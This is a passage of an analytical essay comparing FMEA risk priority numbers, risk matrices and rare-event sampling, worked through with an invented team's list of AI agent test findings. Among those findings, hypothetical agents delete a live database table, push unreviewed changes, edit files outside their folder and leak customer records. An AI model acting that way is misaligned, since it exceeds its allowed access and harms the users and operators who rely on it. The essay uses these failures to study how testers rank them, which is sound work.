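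Ciani and colleagues object that adding the scores makes ties more common. The sum has only 28 possible values, from 3 to 30, and up to 75 combinations of scores can share one of them, compared with 24 for the RPN. They conclude that every alternative they compared has its own limitations, and that the classical RPN is still suitable in many real cases.

But the number of ties matters less than which failures tie. On evenly spaced logarithmic scales, two combinations with the same sum have the same expected loss apart from rounding, whereas two combinations with an RPN of 60 can differ in expected loss by a factor of 300 before any rounding. When two sums tie, the team knows that its scores can't separate the risks and can go back to the measured rates.

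### Fixed cut-offs

Some teams use an RPN cut-off, such as 100 or 200, to decide which failures to act on. AWS advises teams to start with failure modes above 200 and then work down the list. It also sets a target of having mitigations in place for at least 80% of the items above 400.

A cut-off of 200 is a fifth of the maximum RPN, but only 290 of the 1,000 score combinations exceed it, because the values are concentrated at the low end. For comparison, 501 combinations have an RPN above 100 and 102 are above 400. These counts don't predict how many real failures a cut-off will select, because raters don't use all combinations equally often. One reader who commented on Wheeler's column reported that most real RPNs fall in the lower part of the range because teams avoid extreme scores.

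The RPN's ranking errors also affect which failures pass the cut-off. On the AWS scales, a failure that happens less than once a year, severely affects customers and is discovered only when they complain might score 10 × 2 × 10 = 200, just missing the cut-off of more than 200. A minor failure that happens every day and takes some investigation to find might score 4 × 10 × 6 = 240 and pass. In the invented team's list, E passes with 243, while finding D would score only 100 if the engineers settled on an occurrence score of 1.

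The errors can be very large. Compare two invented failures on the team's half-decade scales:

| | Hours of repair work | Failure rate | Escape rate | Scores | RPN | Expected loss (hours per run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 2,000 | 50% | 0.002% | 10, 10, 1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| Second failure | 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 5, 5, 5 | 125 | 0.00002 |

A team that acts only on risk priority numbers above 100 would address the second failure and skip the first, although the first costs a thousand times as much per run.

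Cut-offs also tempt raters to lower scores. Suppose a failure has scores of 8, 5 and 6, for an RPN of 240. If the engineer responsible for it decides that detection should be 5 rather than 6, the RPN falls to 200 and the failure leaves the AWS priority group. The engineer need not be dishonest, since reasonable raters often differ by a point and it is tempting to choose the score that means less work. Teams can reduce the temptation by agreeing on all three scores before anyone multiplies them.

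AIAG (2008), a car industry group, clarified in the fourth edition of its FMEA manual that it does not recommend thresholds on the RPN, and suggested that teams not use the RPN as the primary means of assessing risk. Quality-One likewise notes in its table that no RPN makes action mandatory or excuses a team from acting.

*FMECA Assessment for Railway Safety Critical Systems* argues for a threshold because teams without one often apply countermeasures down the list until the money runs out, which can leave critical risks untreated. It proposes a new method for calculating an RPN threshold, since IEC 60812 does not explain how to set one. The concern is reasonable, but a threshold helps only if the score it applies to tracks the risk. A limit on expected loss, or on severity alone, would address the same concern without the RPN's ranking errors.

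### Whether the RPN is good enough to start a discussion

Defenders of the RPN usually say that nobody should treat it as a measurement. Another reader of Wheeler's column called it "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it". Others argued that careful descriptions of failure modes, causes and controls matter more than the scoring method.

Wheeler accepts part of this. He sees a use for the three separate rankings at the design stage, and he told one reader that an FMEA done without data is better than doing nothing. But he calls the RPN "nonsense squared", so the disagreement is only about whether multiplying the three scores adds anything to them.

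A poor ranking does little harm when the list is short. The invented team can discuss A, B, C and E in one meeting, and somebody will probably notice that deleting a live table is worse than pushing a faulty change. With sixty findings and two hours, the team may get through only the fifteen with the highest RPNs. The defence that discussion will correct a poor ranking doesn't cover the failures left undiscussed.

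The most careful recent defence comes from proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of checking a patient's treatment plan: measuring the dose, analysing the treatment machine's log files, and recalculating the dose with independent software. Experts from five centres scored 44 failure modes, first without any of these checks and then with each one.

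Emert and colleagues accept nearly all the criticisms, including that the scores are ordinal, that different risks can share an RPN, that multiplying amplifies disagreement between raters, and that fixed thresholds are not generally defensible. They keep the product "for pragmatic continuity" and call the result semi-quantitative. They think the RPN can still be used to compare checks on the same workflow if the experts score consistently and readers draw conclusions from broad patterns instead of single RPNs.

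The report nevertheless gives its main results as percentages. Log-file analysis reduced the total RPN by 40.3%, measurement by 34.7% and the second calculation by 8.5%. Emert and colleagues warn that these percentages are not estimates of clinical risk, and that the direction, rough size and location of the changes are more reliable than the exact values.

Their defence holds for the direction of simple changes. If a check lowers one score and raises none, the RPN falls whatever labels the scale has. But some checks add steps, such as extra data transfers, that can introduce new errors. Suppose a check raises occurrence from 2 to 3 and lowers detection from 9 to 7, with severity unchanged. The product of occurrence and detection rises from 18 to 21. If the labels double at each step (1, 2, 4 and so on), the product instead falls from 512 to 256, so even whether the RPN rises or falls depends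 on the labels.

Adding up the RPNs doesn't remove the problem either. The percentages in the proton-therapy report are the change in the total RPN divided by the total before the check. We can apply the same calculation to the four findings, whose RPNs add up to 1,755 and whose expected losses add up to 3.52 hours per run:

| Repair | Change in RPN | Fall in total RPN | Fall in total expected loss |
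|---|---|---|---|
| Cut A's escape rate from 50% to 5% | 500 to 400 | 5.7% | 51% |
| Cut B's failure rate from 5% to 0.5% | 512 to 384 | 7.3% | 13% |

The repair to B looks better by total RPN, although the repair to A removes four times as much expected loss. The proton-therapy report may still have its three methods in the right order. A gap as wide as the one between 8.5% and 34.7% may well remain under a better calculation, but the gap between 34.7% and 40.3% might not.

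Emert and colleagues could test how much their results depend on multiplying scores by repeating the comparison with the percentages they assign to their occurrence and detection scores. They describe both scales as highly non-linear. An occurrence score of 1 means a failure rate of 0.01%, and a detection score of 10 means that more than 20% of failures go undetected, so at least 0.002% of cases would contain an undetected failure. An occurrence score of 3 and a detection score of 4 mean rates of 0.05% and 1%, so 0.0005% of cases would contain one. The first pair of scores has the smaller product, 10 against 12, but at least four times as many undetected failures.

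A better formula can't remove uncertainty in the scores. If each of B's scores could be one point higher or lower, its RPN could range from 343 to 729. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, but on the half-decade scales the expected loss differs by a factor of about 1,000. *Probability Distribution of Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Mahmoudvand, Fiori Maccioni and colleagues, 2025) models the whole spread of possible RPNs instead of a single value. This shows the uncertainty, but the spread is still measured in RPN points, so it has the same uneven relation to risk.

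For finding A, the 1,000 runs are consistent with occurrence scores from 3 to 6, so its RPN could range from 300 to 600 and its sum from 23 to 26. Either method could rank A above or below B. More runs would narrow the range for both methods, but if they confirmed a failure rate of 0.2%, B would still have the higher RPN.

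## Placing findings in a risk matrix

A risk matrix needs only a severity score and a likelihood score for each finding, so the hypothetical team can build one from its existing scales. It merges the ten scores on each scale into five levels, so that 1 and 2 become level 1, 3 and 4 become level 2, and so on. Each level covers a factor of ten, except the open-ended ones. The number in each cell is its severity level multiplied by its likelihood level, and the letters mark the findings.

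| Share of runs that fail | Under 0.3 hours (1) | 0.3 to 3 hours (2) | 3 to 30 hours (3) | 30 to 300 hours (4) | Over 300 hours (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% (5) | 5 | 10: E | 15: C | 20 | 25 |
| 1 to 10% (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16: B | 20 |
| 0.1 to 1% (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15: A |
| 0.01 to 0.1% (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Under 0.01% (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Suppose the team colours products of 15 or more red, products from 5 to 14 yellow, and lower products green. Findings A, B and C are then red, and E is yellow. D belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on the disputed occurrence score.

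The matrix leaves out detection, so it should be compared with the loss before any checks, which is the failure rate times the repair hours.

| Finding | Cell (severity, likelihood) | Product | Loss before detection (hours per run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. Pushes an unreviewed change | (4, 4) | 16 | 10 |
| A. Deletes a live database table | (5, 3) | 15 | 4 |
| C. Edits files outside the folder | (3, 5) | 15 | 2 |
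| E. Posts needless comments | (2, 5) | 10 | 0.1 |

The products rank the most costly failure first and the least costly last. However, A and C have the same product although A costs twice as much, and the products don't show how much the costs differ. E's product is two-thirds of C's, but E costs a twentieth as much.

Loss before detection is a poor basis for choosing repairs, though, because existing checks stop 95% of B's faulty changes. The team can instead count only the failures that get past the checks, which are 0.1% of runs for A, 0.25% for B, 20% for C and 4% for E. B then moves to (4, 3) with a product of 12, E moves to (2, 4) with a product of 8, and C stays at 15. A's 0.1% lies on the border between two rows, so its product is either 15 in the upper row, tied with C for first, or 10 in the lower row, third behind B. Either way, A has the largest expected loss of the four, at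 2 hours per run.

### How many pairs a matrix can put in order

Cox (2008) claims in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. We can check this fraction on a small grid. Let likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and split both at 0.5. A hazard is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, each of the four cells contains a quarter of them.

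The ratings are certain to order two hazards correctly only when one is high and the other low, which happens in 2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 12.5%, of pairs. In 37.5% of pairs, the two hazards have the same rating. In the remaining 50%, one hazard is medium and the other is high or low, and the ratings usually order them correctly but can be wrong. Cox's figure is therefore plausible, but it reflects a strict test that doesn't count orderings that are only probably correct.

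Cox uses the term range compression for identical ratings of very different risks. Cell (4, 4) in the team's grid holds one failure that loses 30 hours in 1% of runs and another that loses 300 hours in 10% of runs. Their average losses are 0.3 and 30 hours per run, a hundredfold difference. With the original ten levels, each ordinary cell would cover about a tenfold range of losses per run, but the team would have 100 cells to fill and might as well plot the rates and hours directly.

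### Rules for colouring the cells

Cox also worked out three minimum conditions a matrix must meet to agree with a calculation of probability times impact. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them, using red for the highest priority and green for the lowest.

**Weak consistency** requires every hazard in a red cell to carry more risk than every hazard in a green cell. This rules out many grids, because no red cell can share an edge with a green one. For example, a red cell and a green cell might both cover severities from 0.5 to 1, with the red cell above a likelihood of 0.5 and the green cell below it. A hazard with severity 0.95 and likelihood 0.45 is then green with a risk of 0.43, while a hazard with severity 0.55 and likelihood 0.55 is red with a risk of 0.30. The same reversal happens at any shared edge, because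 lines of equal risk slope downwards while cell edges are horizontal or vertical.

A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the left column, because those cells reach down to a likelihood or a severity of zero and so contain hazards with almost no risk. A weakly consistent grid needs at least three colours, because red and green cells would touch somewhere in a grid with only those two, and weak consistency doesn't allow that.

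**Betweenness** requires that a small rise in likelihood and severity never move a hazard straight from green to red. A common 3 × 3 design fails this requirement. It has three red cells in the upper right, three green cells in the lower left and three yellow cells on the diagonal between them. The yellow cells touch only at their corners, so a hazard can cross from green to red where they meet. If the bands split at one third and two thirds, a hazard with severity 0.33 and likelihood 0.66 is green, and one with severity 0.34 and likelihood 0.67 is red, although its risk is only 5% higher.

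**Consistent colouring** requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can do this exactly, because lines of equal risk cut through the cells, so Cox applies the requirement only to red and green cells and allows exceptions in yellow ones.

Together, the three conditions make every cell in the left column and bottom row green, and they keep red out of the second column and second row. For a 3 × 3 grid with three colours, only one colouring remains:

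| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low likelihood** | Green | Green | Green |

A 4 × 4 grid also has only one permitted colouring, with four red cells in the upper right, seven green cells along the left and bottom, and five yellow cells between them.

The invented team's grid satisfies weak consistency. The smallest loss from a red failure is 0.3 hours per run, and the largest from a green failure is 0.03. But the grid violates consistent colouring. Failures in cells (2, 3) and (4, 1) both lose at most 0.03 hours per run, yet (2, 3) is yellow because its product is 6, and (4, 1) is green because its product is 4.

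A yellow failure can also be worse than a red one. A failure that loses 250 hours in 0.9% of runs is yellow, with a product of 12, and its average loss is 2.25 hours per run. A failure that loses 4 hours in 11% of runs is red, with a product of 15, but its average loss is 0.44 hours per run.

Under Cox's rules, the only permitted 3 × 3 grid colours a hazard of maximum severity green as long as its likelihood is below one third, which many safety engineers would not accept. The rules also assume that severity has a maximum, but the team's top band has no upper limit. The cell for failures with losses over 300 hours in under 0.01% of runs therefore includes both trivial and enormous expected losses, so yellow is the only colour that doesn't break weak consistency there.

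### When grave failures are rare and mild ones common

Cox's most serious charge is that matrices can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, which uses the 2 × 2 grid from above and sets frequency equal to a constant minus severity. With 0.75 as the constant, some hazards on that line are:

| Severity | Likelihood | Rating | Risk (severity × likelihood) |
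|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | Medium | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |

The risk is s × (0.75 − s), where s is the severity. It peaks at s = 0.375 and falls on both sides. Hazards in the low cell have severities from 0.25 to 0.5, a range centred on the peak, so their risks run from 0.125 to 0.141. Every medium hazard has a risk below 0.125. Vatanpour and colleagues say that "most" medium points carry less risk than any low point, but on this line all of them do. The same holds if 0.75 is replaced by any constant between 0.5 and 1, because the low cell's range is always centred on the peak.

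If severities are spread evenly along the line, a third of the hazards are rated low and two-thirds medium. Two random hazards have different ratings 44% of the time, and the matrix orders all of those pairs wrongly. If we toss a coin for the other 56%, we order only 28% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% if we toss a coin for every pair.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on twelve infections patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. They used reported frequencies for 1987 to 1996 and gave each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, which is the pattern Cox warned about. Risks in the low category ranged from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

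The matrix did not put any of the real infections in a higher category than one with a greater risk. The Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a risk of 90, above everything rated low. To find a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate four extra hazards from it. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while the TT virus was rated low with a fitted risk of 10. The test is weak evidence either way, because the reversal depends on invented hazards and the risks of the real ones depend on severities that the researchers assigned by judgement in powers of ten.

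Severity and occurrence are probably negatively correlated in agent failures too, because of which failures remain at the end of a test campaign. Before formal testing begins, developers notice and fix severe failures that happen often. Testers rarely write up failures that are both mild and uncommon. The remaining failures range from common and mild to rare and severe. The four findings fit this pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.8, but they are invented and are not evidence about real agents. *What's in a number?* (Wolters Kluwer, 2018) quotes Cox's suggestion that the pattern might be common wherever frequent, mild events mix with rare, severe ones.

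The same article gives an example from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance on safety management, where a nuisance that is likely to occur many times scores 10 and an event that might cause serious injuries scores 9. The invented team's grid has the same flaw. Finding E scores 10, while a failure that takes up 25 hours in 0.8% of runs would score 9, even though it averages 0.2 hours per run, twice as much as E.

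### A fuel leak under the military standard

Reversals also occur on the larger grids that engineers use in practice. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses the matrix from MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the US military's standard for system safety. The matrix has five frequency levels, which run from frequent through probable, occasional and remote down to improbable. The table shows which levels lead to each rating:

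| Severity of the hazard | Rating is high | Rating is medium | Rating is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic** | From frequent down to remote | Improbable only | Never |
| **Critical** | From frequent down to occasional | Remote only | Improbable only |
| **Marginal** | Frequent only | Probable and occasional | Remote and improbable |
| **Negligible** | Never | Frequent only | From probable down to improbable |

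Suppose one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. An analyst could reasonably call both leaks frequent. The first would get a medium rating because an ounce is a negligible spill, and the second would get a high rating because 10 pounds is marginal or even critical. But the first machine loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

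The reversal happens because the top frequency band has no upper limit, so 840 leaks a week and one leak a week fall in the same row. An analyst could avoid it by treating the drip as a single continuous leak and scoring the severity of a week's total.

Testers face the same choice about what to count. Suppose the half hour that finding E wastes comes from 60 comments that take half a minute each to read. Scoring a single comment lowers the severity to level 1 and the product from 10 to 5, while scoring the whole run keeps the product at 10. Counting runs also limits the width of the top likelihood band. A failure can't happen in more than 100% of runs, so the band "over 10%" covers at most a factor of ten.

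### Rankings that change with the scoring direction

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended matrices and showed them in use. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions. In eight, a hazard in a yellow cell could have a larger expected loss than hazards in red cells.

Thomas and colleagues also found that papers number the bands in opposite directions. Most give the worst band the highest number. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) reports that five of the 30 give it a 1, so the lowest product marks the most urgent risk. The choice of direction changes the ranking in an example that Thomas and colleagues adapted from a published paper on drilling. The expected losses below use their assumed costs of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million.

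| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1 to 5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (ranks 1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (ranks 2nd) | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5 to 20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) | $2.5 million |

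Reversing both scales moves the blowout from last place to first because its two scores are far apart. As with the RPN, uneven scores lower the product, which lowers the blowout's rank only when a high product means high urgency. Adding the scores avoids this, because reversing both scales then reverses the order of the sums and leaves the urgency ranking unchanged.

The hypothetical team's findings also change rank if the team numbers the worst level 1. A and C then tie for first with a product of 3, and B and E tie for last with a product of 4, although B costs a hundred times as much as E before detection.

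Thomas and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depends on where the bands begin and end. They made each probability band wider than the one below it by a fixed multiplier, which they varied. With 6 as the worst score, the blowout tied for first place at a multiplier of 2.20 and came last at 2.25. The increase moved the border between two bands from 4.8% to 5.1%, past the blowout's probability of 5%, which lowered its score by a point.

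Papers also define the bands differently. "Frequent" means more than once a year in two of the 30 papers and more than once in ten years in another.

Their remaining criticism is less convincing. They borrow the lie factor, which is the relative change in a quantity divided by the relative change in its score. Between the third and fourth cost bands in the drilling example, the cost rises 11.4 times as fast as the score. However, any logarithmic scale has a large lie factor. On the invented team's grid, the factor between levels 3 and 4 is 27, because the hours rise tenfold while the score rises by a third. A large lie factor is a good reason not to multiply the scores or read them as amounts, but a team that knows each step means a factor of ten can still use them.

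### How people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on how readers interpret risk matrices, modelled on the one in the UK National Risk Register. The register has five likelihood bands, each about five times as high as the one below: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and over 25%. The 2017 edition numbered them 1 to 5, which doesn't show that the steps are fivefold.

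In the first experiment, 1,426 people, representative of the UK population by age and sex, saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Text only | 7.21 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix whose cells grow towards the top right | 7.75 |

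People did significantly better than with a short paragraph of text only when they used the matrix with growing cells, and the difference was small. On average, they got fewer than half of the questions right in every format.

The second experiment randomly assigned 1,273 new participants to one of 12 versions, which combined three formats, two ways of explaining the bands and two ways of numbering them. Half the participants saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one before. The average score was 7.61 with the 1 to 5 numbering and 10.39 with the fivefold numbering. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers left out questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could work out directly from the fivefold labels.

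The labels affected scores more than the grid did. With fivefold labels and a separate key, people who read plain text scored 10.91, slightly above the 10.32 for people who used the standard matrix. When the explanations were built into the axes or the sentences instead, the matrix group scored 10.86 and the text group scored 9.19.

The participants were members of the public who saw one or two risks at a time, labelled only A and B, so the scores may not carry over to engineers who use the same grid every week. Sutherland and colleagues measured whether people understood the information and did not test whether a matrix leads to better decisions about repairs. They also asked people to choose between lowering a flood risk by one level of impact and lowering it by one level of likelihood, at the same cost. People slightly preferred reducing the impact, whichever format they saw.

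### What defenders of the matrix reply

Cox asked people to use risk matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them, but he did not recommend giving them up. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices entirely and want them to inform decisions but not determine them. Krisper would replace them with fully quantitative methods, and Thomas and colleagues would replace them with decision analysis methods.

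Most of the practical case for risk matrices comes from Julian Talbot (2018), who carries out security risk assessments. He says that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, gives some consistency, presents complicated data concisely and starts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Thomas and colleagues partly concede the last point, accepting that any method that gets people talking about the risks will help. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, when Bratvold presented the paper in 2013, some oil engineers replied that matrices communicate well despite their flaws, and he answered that matrices lead people into "the wrong conversation".

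In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) argues that the critics test badly designed matrices in isolation, without the threat assessments, data and discussion that a competent assessor would add. He points out that hardly anyone uses a 2 × 2 grid. He also objects to the drilling example, arguing that no tool could sensibly rate a blowout as a single risk because it is an event with many possible causes and consequences.

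Talbot's objection to the 2 × 2 grid is fair, and it weakens the claim that matrices are worse than a coin toss in ordinary use. It doesn't apply to the fuel leak, which Cox placed on a military grid with 20 cells. Talbot is also right that vague descriptions would spoil any method, but the ranking in the drilling example changed when the numbering changed, even though the descriptions stayed the same.

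Talbot responds to the objection about negative correlation by arguing that rare disasters and common nuisances are hard for every kind of risk assessment and need different management. These risks are hard to estimate, but multiplying estimated likelihood by estimated severity ranks every hazard on Cox's line correctly, so the grid causes the reversal. Talbot's account of real risk registers also supports Cox's premise of negative correlation. He says that organisations have usually either dealt with risks that are both likely and severe or gone out of business, and that nobody bothers to record risks that are neither.

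On resolution, Talbot says that a list of several hundred risks usually merges into 30 to 50, and that treating the top ten well tends to take care of the next 20. Testers can merge findings in the same way. However, the team's grid has only 14 possible products, so with 30 failure modes, several would probably tie around tenth place, and the team would need something other than the matrix to choose the top ten. Talbot would leave that choice to a separate evaluation step, which he says the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 places after the analysis. A team that follows his advice uses the matrix to prepare a discussion, and the quality of its decisions depends mainly on that discussion.

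He also argues that many successful organisations use matrices, but many unsuccessful ones presumably do too, and he reports finding no evidence that links an organisation's survival to using them. Cox found little research on whether matrices improve decisions, Thomas and colleagues found no study showing that they do, and Talbot complains that researchers have neglected the benefits. Both sides therefore lack a test of whether matrices lead to better decisions.

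In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues that a matrix's colours and numbers mean nothing unless the person who makes the decision chose them, because risk also depends on how much that person wants to avoid each outcome. His example is a US Army matrix with a number in each cell. Each number is 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level, although Wall describes it as a product of weighted scores. A catastrophe that almost never happens gets 2.8, the same as a marginal loss that is highly likely.

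A matrix's makers could use this to defend some of the reversals. Someone may honestly consider 10 pounds of fuel in one spill worse than 52.5 pounds in drips. But the makers would have to say so before drawing the grid, and most published matrices include no such statement.

### Logarithmic axes

In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposes a matrix with logarithmic axes, which separates hazards better when their risks differ by large factors. He demonstrates it on a hypothetical example and checks it against earlier rules for designing matrices.

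Logarithmic axes help because they turn the lines of equal risk from curves into straight lines that fall one step in likelihood for each step up in severity. Cells along a falling diagonal then cover the same range of risks, so the designer can give them all the same colour.

The invented team's bands are already logarithmic, so it can get this benefit if it colours the cells by the sum of the two levels instead of the product. If sums of 8 or more are red, 6 and 7 are yellow, and 5 or less are green, cells (2, 3) and (4, 1) both become green. Reversing the numbering no longer changes the order. The team can also follow Sutherland and colleagues and label the levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so readers see the size of each step. Multiplying those labels is valid and gives the same ranking as adding the levels.

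Negative correlation does less harm on this grid. When frequency falls about as fast as severity rises, the findings line up along one diagonal and mostly tie, so the team can see that the matrix has not separated them. A, B and C each have a sum of 8, and E has a sum of 7.

The grid is still coarse. Each ordinary cell covers a hundredfold range of loss, so neighbouring diagonals overlap, and the order of two findings is certain only if they are at least two diagonals apart. The matrix therefore can't establish that A is worse than E. The measured rates and hours show that it is, and they also separate A, B and C, so with only four findings the matrix adds little beyond a picture for the meeting.

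## Rare failures with catastrophic effects

Finding D is a leak of customer records that a tester saw once and that did not recur in 1,000 reruns. It has been missing from the rankings because the engineers disagree about its occurrence score. Its severity and detection scores are both 10, so its RPN is 100 times the occurrence score the team chooses. Its expected loss is the failure rate × 0.5 × 100,000 hours.

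| How the engineers read the reruns | Assumed failure rate | Occurrence | RPN | Expected loss (hours per run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is close to zero | Near 0 | 1 | 100 | Near 0 |
| Half a failure in 1,001 runs | 0.05% | 4 | 400 | 25 |
| The highest rate that fits the record at 95% confidence | 0.299% | 5 | 500 | 150 |

With an occurrence of 1, D ranks last of the five findings, below finding E, needless comments (243). With an occurrence of 5, D ties with A and C, and B still leads with 512. None of the three readings puts D first, although at a rate of 0.05%, D would cost twelve times as much per run as A, the most expensive of the others.

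D has a higher expected loss than A if it happens more than once in 25,000 runs, and a lower expected loss than E only if it happens less than once in 2.5 million. The 1,000 reruns are too few to distinguish these cases, because an agent that leaked records once in 25,000 runs would get through them without a leak 96% of the time. The reruns also cover only one task, so even the 150-hour figure depends on the rate being no higher on other tasks.

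### Three faults behind the low rank

The severity scale stops at 10, an occurrence score of 1 is given for missing evidence as if the failure were known to be rare, and multiplying the scores lets one low score cancel two high ones. The team can correct these faults separately to see how much each one matters. If it extends the severity scale upwards, with each level still about 3.2 times the one below, finding A's 2,000 hours stay at level 10 and finding D's 100,000 hours reach level 14.

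| Calculation | D, occurrence 1 | D, occurrence 5 | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, severity stops at 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 512 | 243 |
| Product, severity continues | 140 | 700 | 500 | 512 | 243 |
| Sum, severity stops at 10 | 21 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 21 |
| Sum, severity continues | 25 | 29 | 25 | 24 | 21 |

A longer severity scale puts D first if its occurrence score is 5, but with a score of 1, its product is still well below E's. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them, while keeping the original scale, only brings D level with E. With the longer scale and addition together, D ties with A even at an occurrence score of 1. This is about right, because at the top of that band (0.003%) D causes a loss of 1.5 hours per run, compared with 2 for A.

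On the ten-point scale, D's product exceeds E's only when D's occurrence score is at least 3. That score starts at 0.01% of runs, a rate at which D already causes an average loss of 5 hours per run, 250 times as much as E.

### Top levels without a ceiling

Published scales also have top levels with no stated upper limit. In the radiotherapy scales that Emert and colleagues used, the top levels are "catastrophic" for severity, more than 5% for occurrence and more than 20% for detection. Percentages stop at 100, so the top occurrence level covers at most a factor of 20 and the top detection level a factor of 5, but "catastrophic" has no upper limit. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021) uses a scale that rates every "safety issue" 9 or 10, so the ratings for a cut finger and a fatal fire can differ by at most one point.

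The ten-level scale is only a convention, so a team that scores in hours can add more levels. Its new RPNs won't be comparable with those in old worksheets, but that is a small loss. A team that has to keep ten levels can write the estimated hours next to every score of 10, so readers can see the fiftyfold gap between A and D.

### Rare, or only unseen

An occurrence score of 1 on the invented team's scale means a failure rate under 0.003%. By the rule of three, justifying that score takes about 100,000 runs without a failure, so an engineer who gives D a 1 after 1,000 reruns would need 100 times as many. The lowest occurrence level on the 2021 scale is for rates of 1 in 1,000,000 or less, which would take 3 million clean runs to justify.

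A better entry for D is "not measured, at most 5". This separates D from a failure that really is rare, and lets the next engineer see that more testing could change the score. The difference matters more as use grows. According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), language models now handle so many requests that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

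Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes even more runs than showing that the rate is below a limit. With 300,000 clean runs, a team can show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs. To estimate a rate of that size, it has to see the failure several times, which may take on the order of a million samples according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Developers of large services sometimes have that much data. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million recorded ChatGPT conversations. Finding no failures in that many conversations would cap the failure rate at about 1 in 430,000, provided that the graders missed nothing.

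Safety engineers faced this limit long before AI agents existed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes how IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists the number of failure-free demands needed to support a reliability claim, but also notes that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody can quantitatively confirm such reliability for software.

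All of these counts concern a failure the team has already named. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can check the bound after every run and stop once it is low enough. The method was tried on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 kinds with help from a language model. Getting the bound down to 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, whereas about 30 clean runs would be enough to reach the same bound for a single named failure. Most of the 538 kinds were presumably ordinary mistakes, and a team could count only the severe ones, but its bound would still be far above 0.003%.

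### Testing where the failure is likely

Instead of running 100,000 tests, a team can test in conditions that make the failure more likely and then correct for how rare those conditions are. Suppose the team's logs show that in 1% of ordinary runs, the agent has customer records open while it writes to an outsider. The team builds 1,000 varied tasks of this kind and sees no leak. The leak rate in such tasks is then at most about 0.3%, so the rate over all runs is at most about 0.01 × 0.3% = 0.003%. This is the same bound that 100,000 ordinary runs without a leak would give, as long as the agent can't leak records in the other 99% of runs.

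Li and colleagues make a similar correction. They weight each failure by how often its task occurs in real use divided by how often the task occurs in the test, and they require this ratio to stay below a fixed limit. A test that leaves out 99% of ordinary tasks breaks that condition, so a team using their method would include some ordinary tasks in the test.

Researchers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure by altering the model so that it fails more often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights until the unwanted output is common. They then count each unwanted output in proportion to the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If 20% of the altered model's outputs are bad, and each is 10,000 times as likely as under the original model, the original rate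 is 0.2/10,000, or 0.002%.

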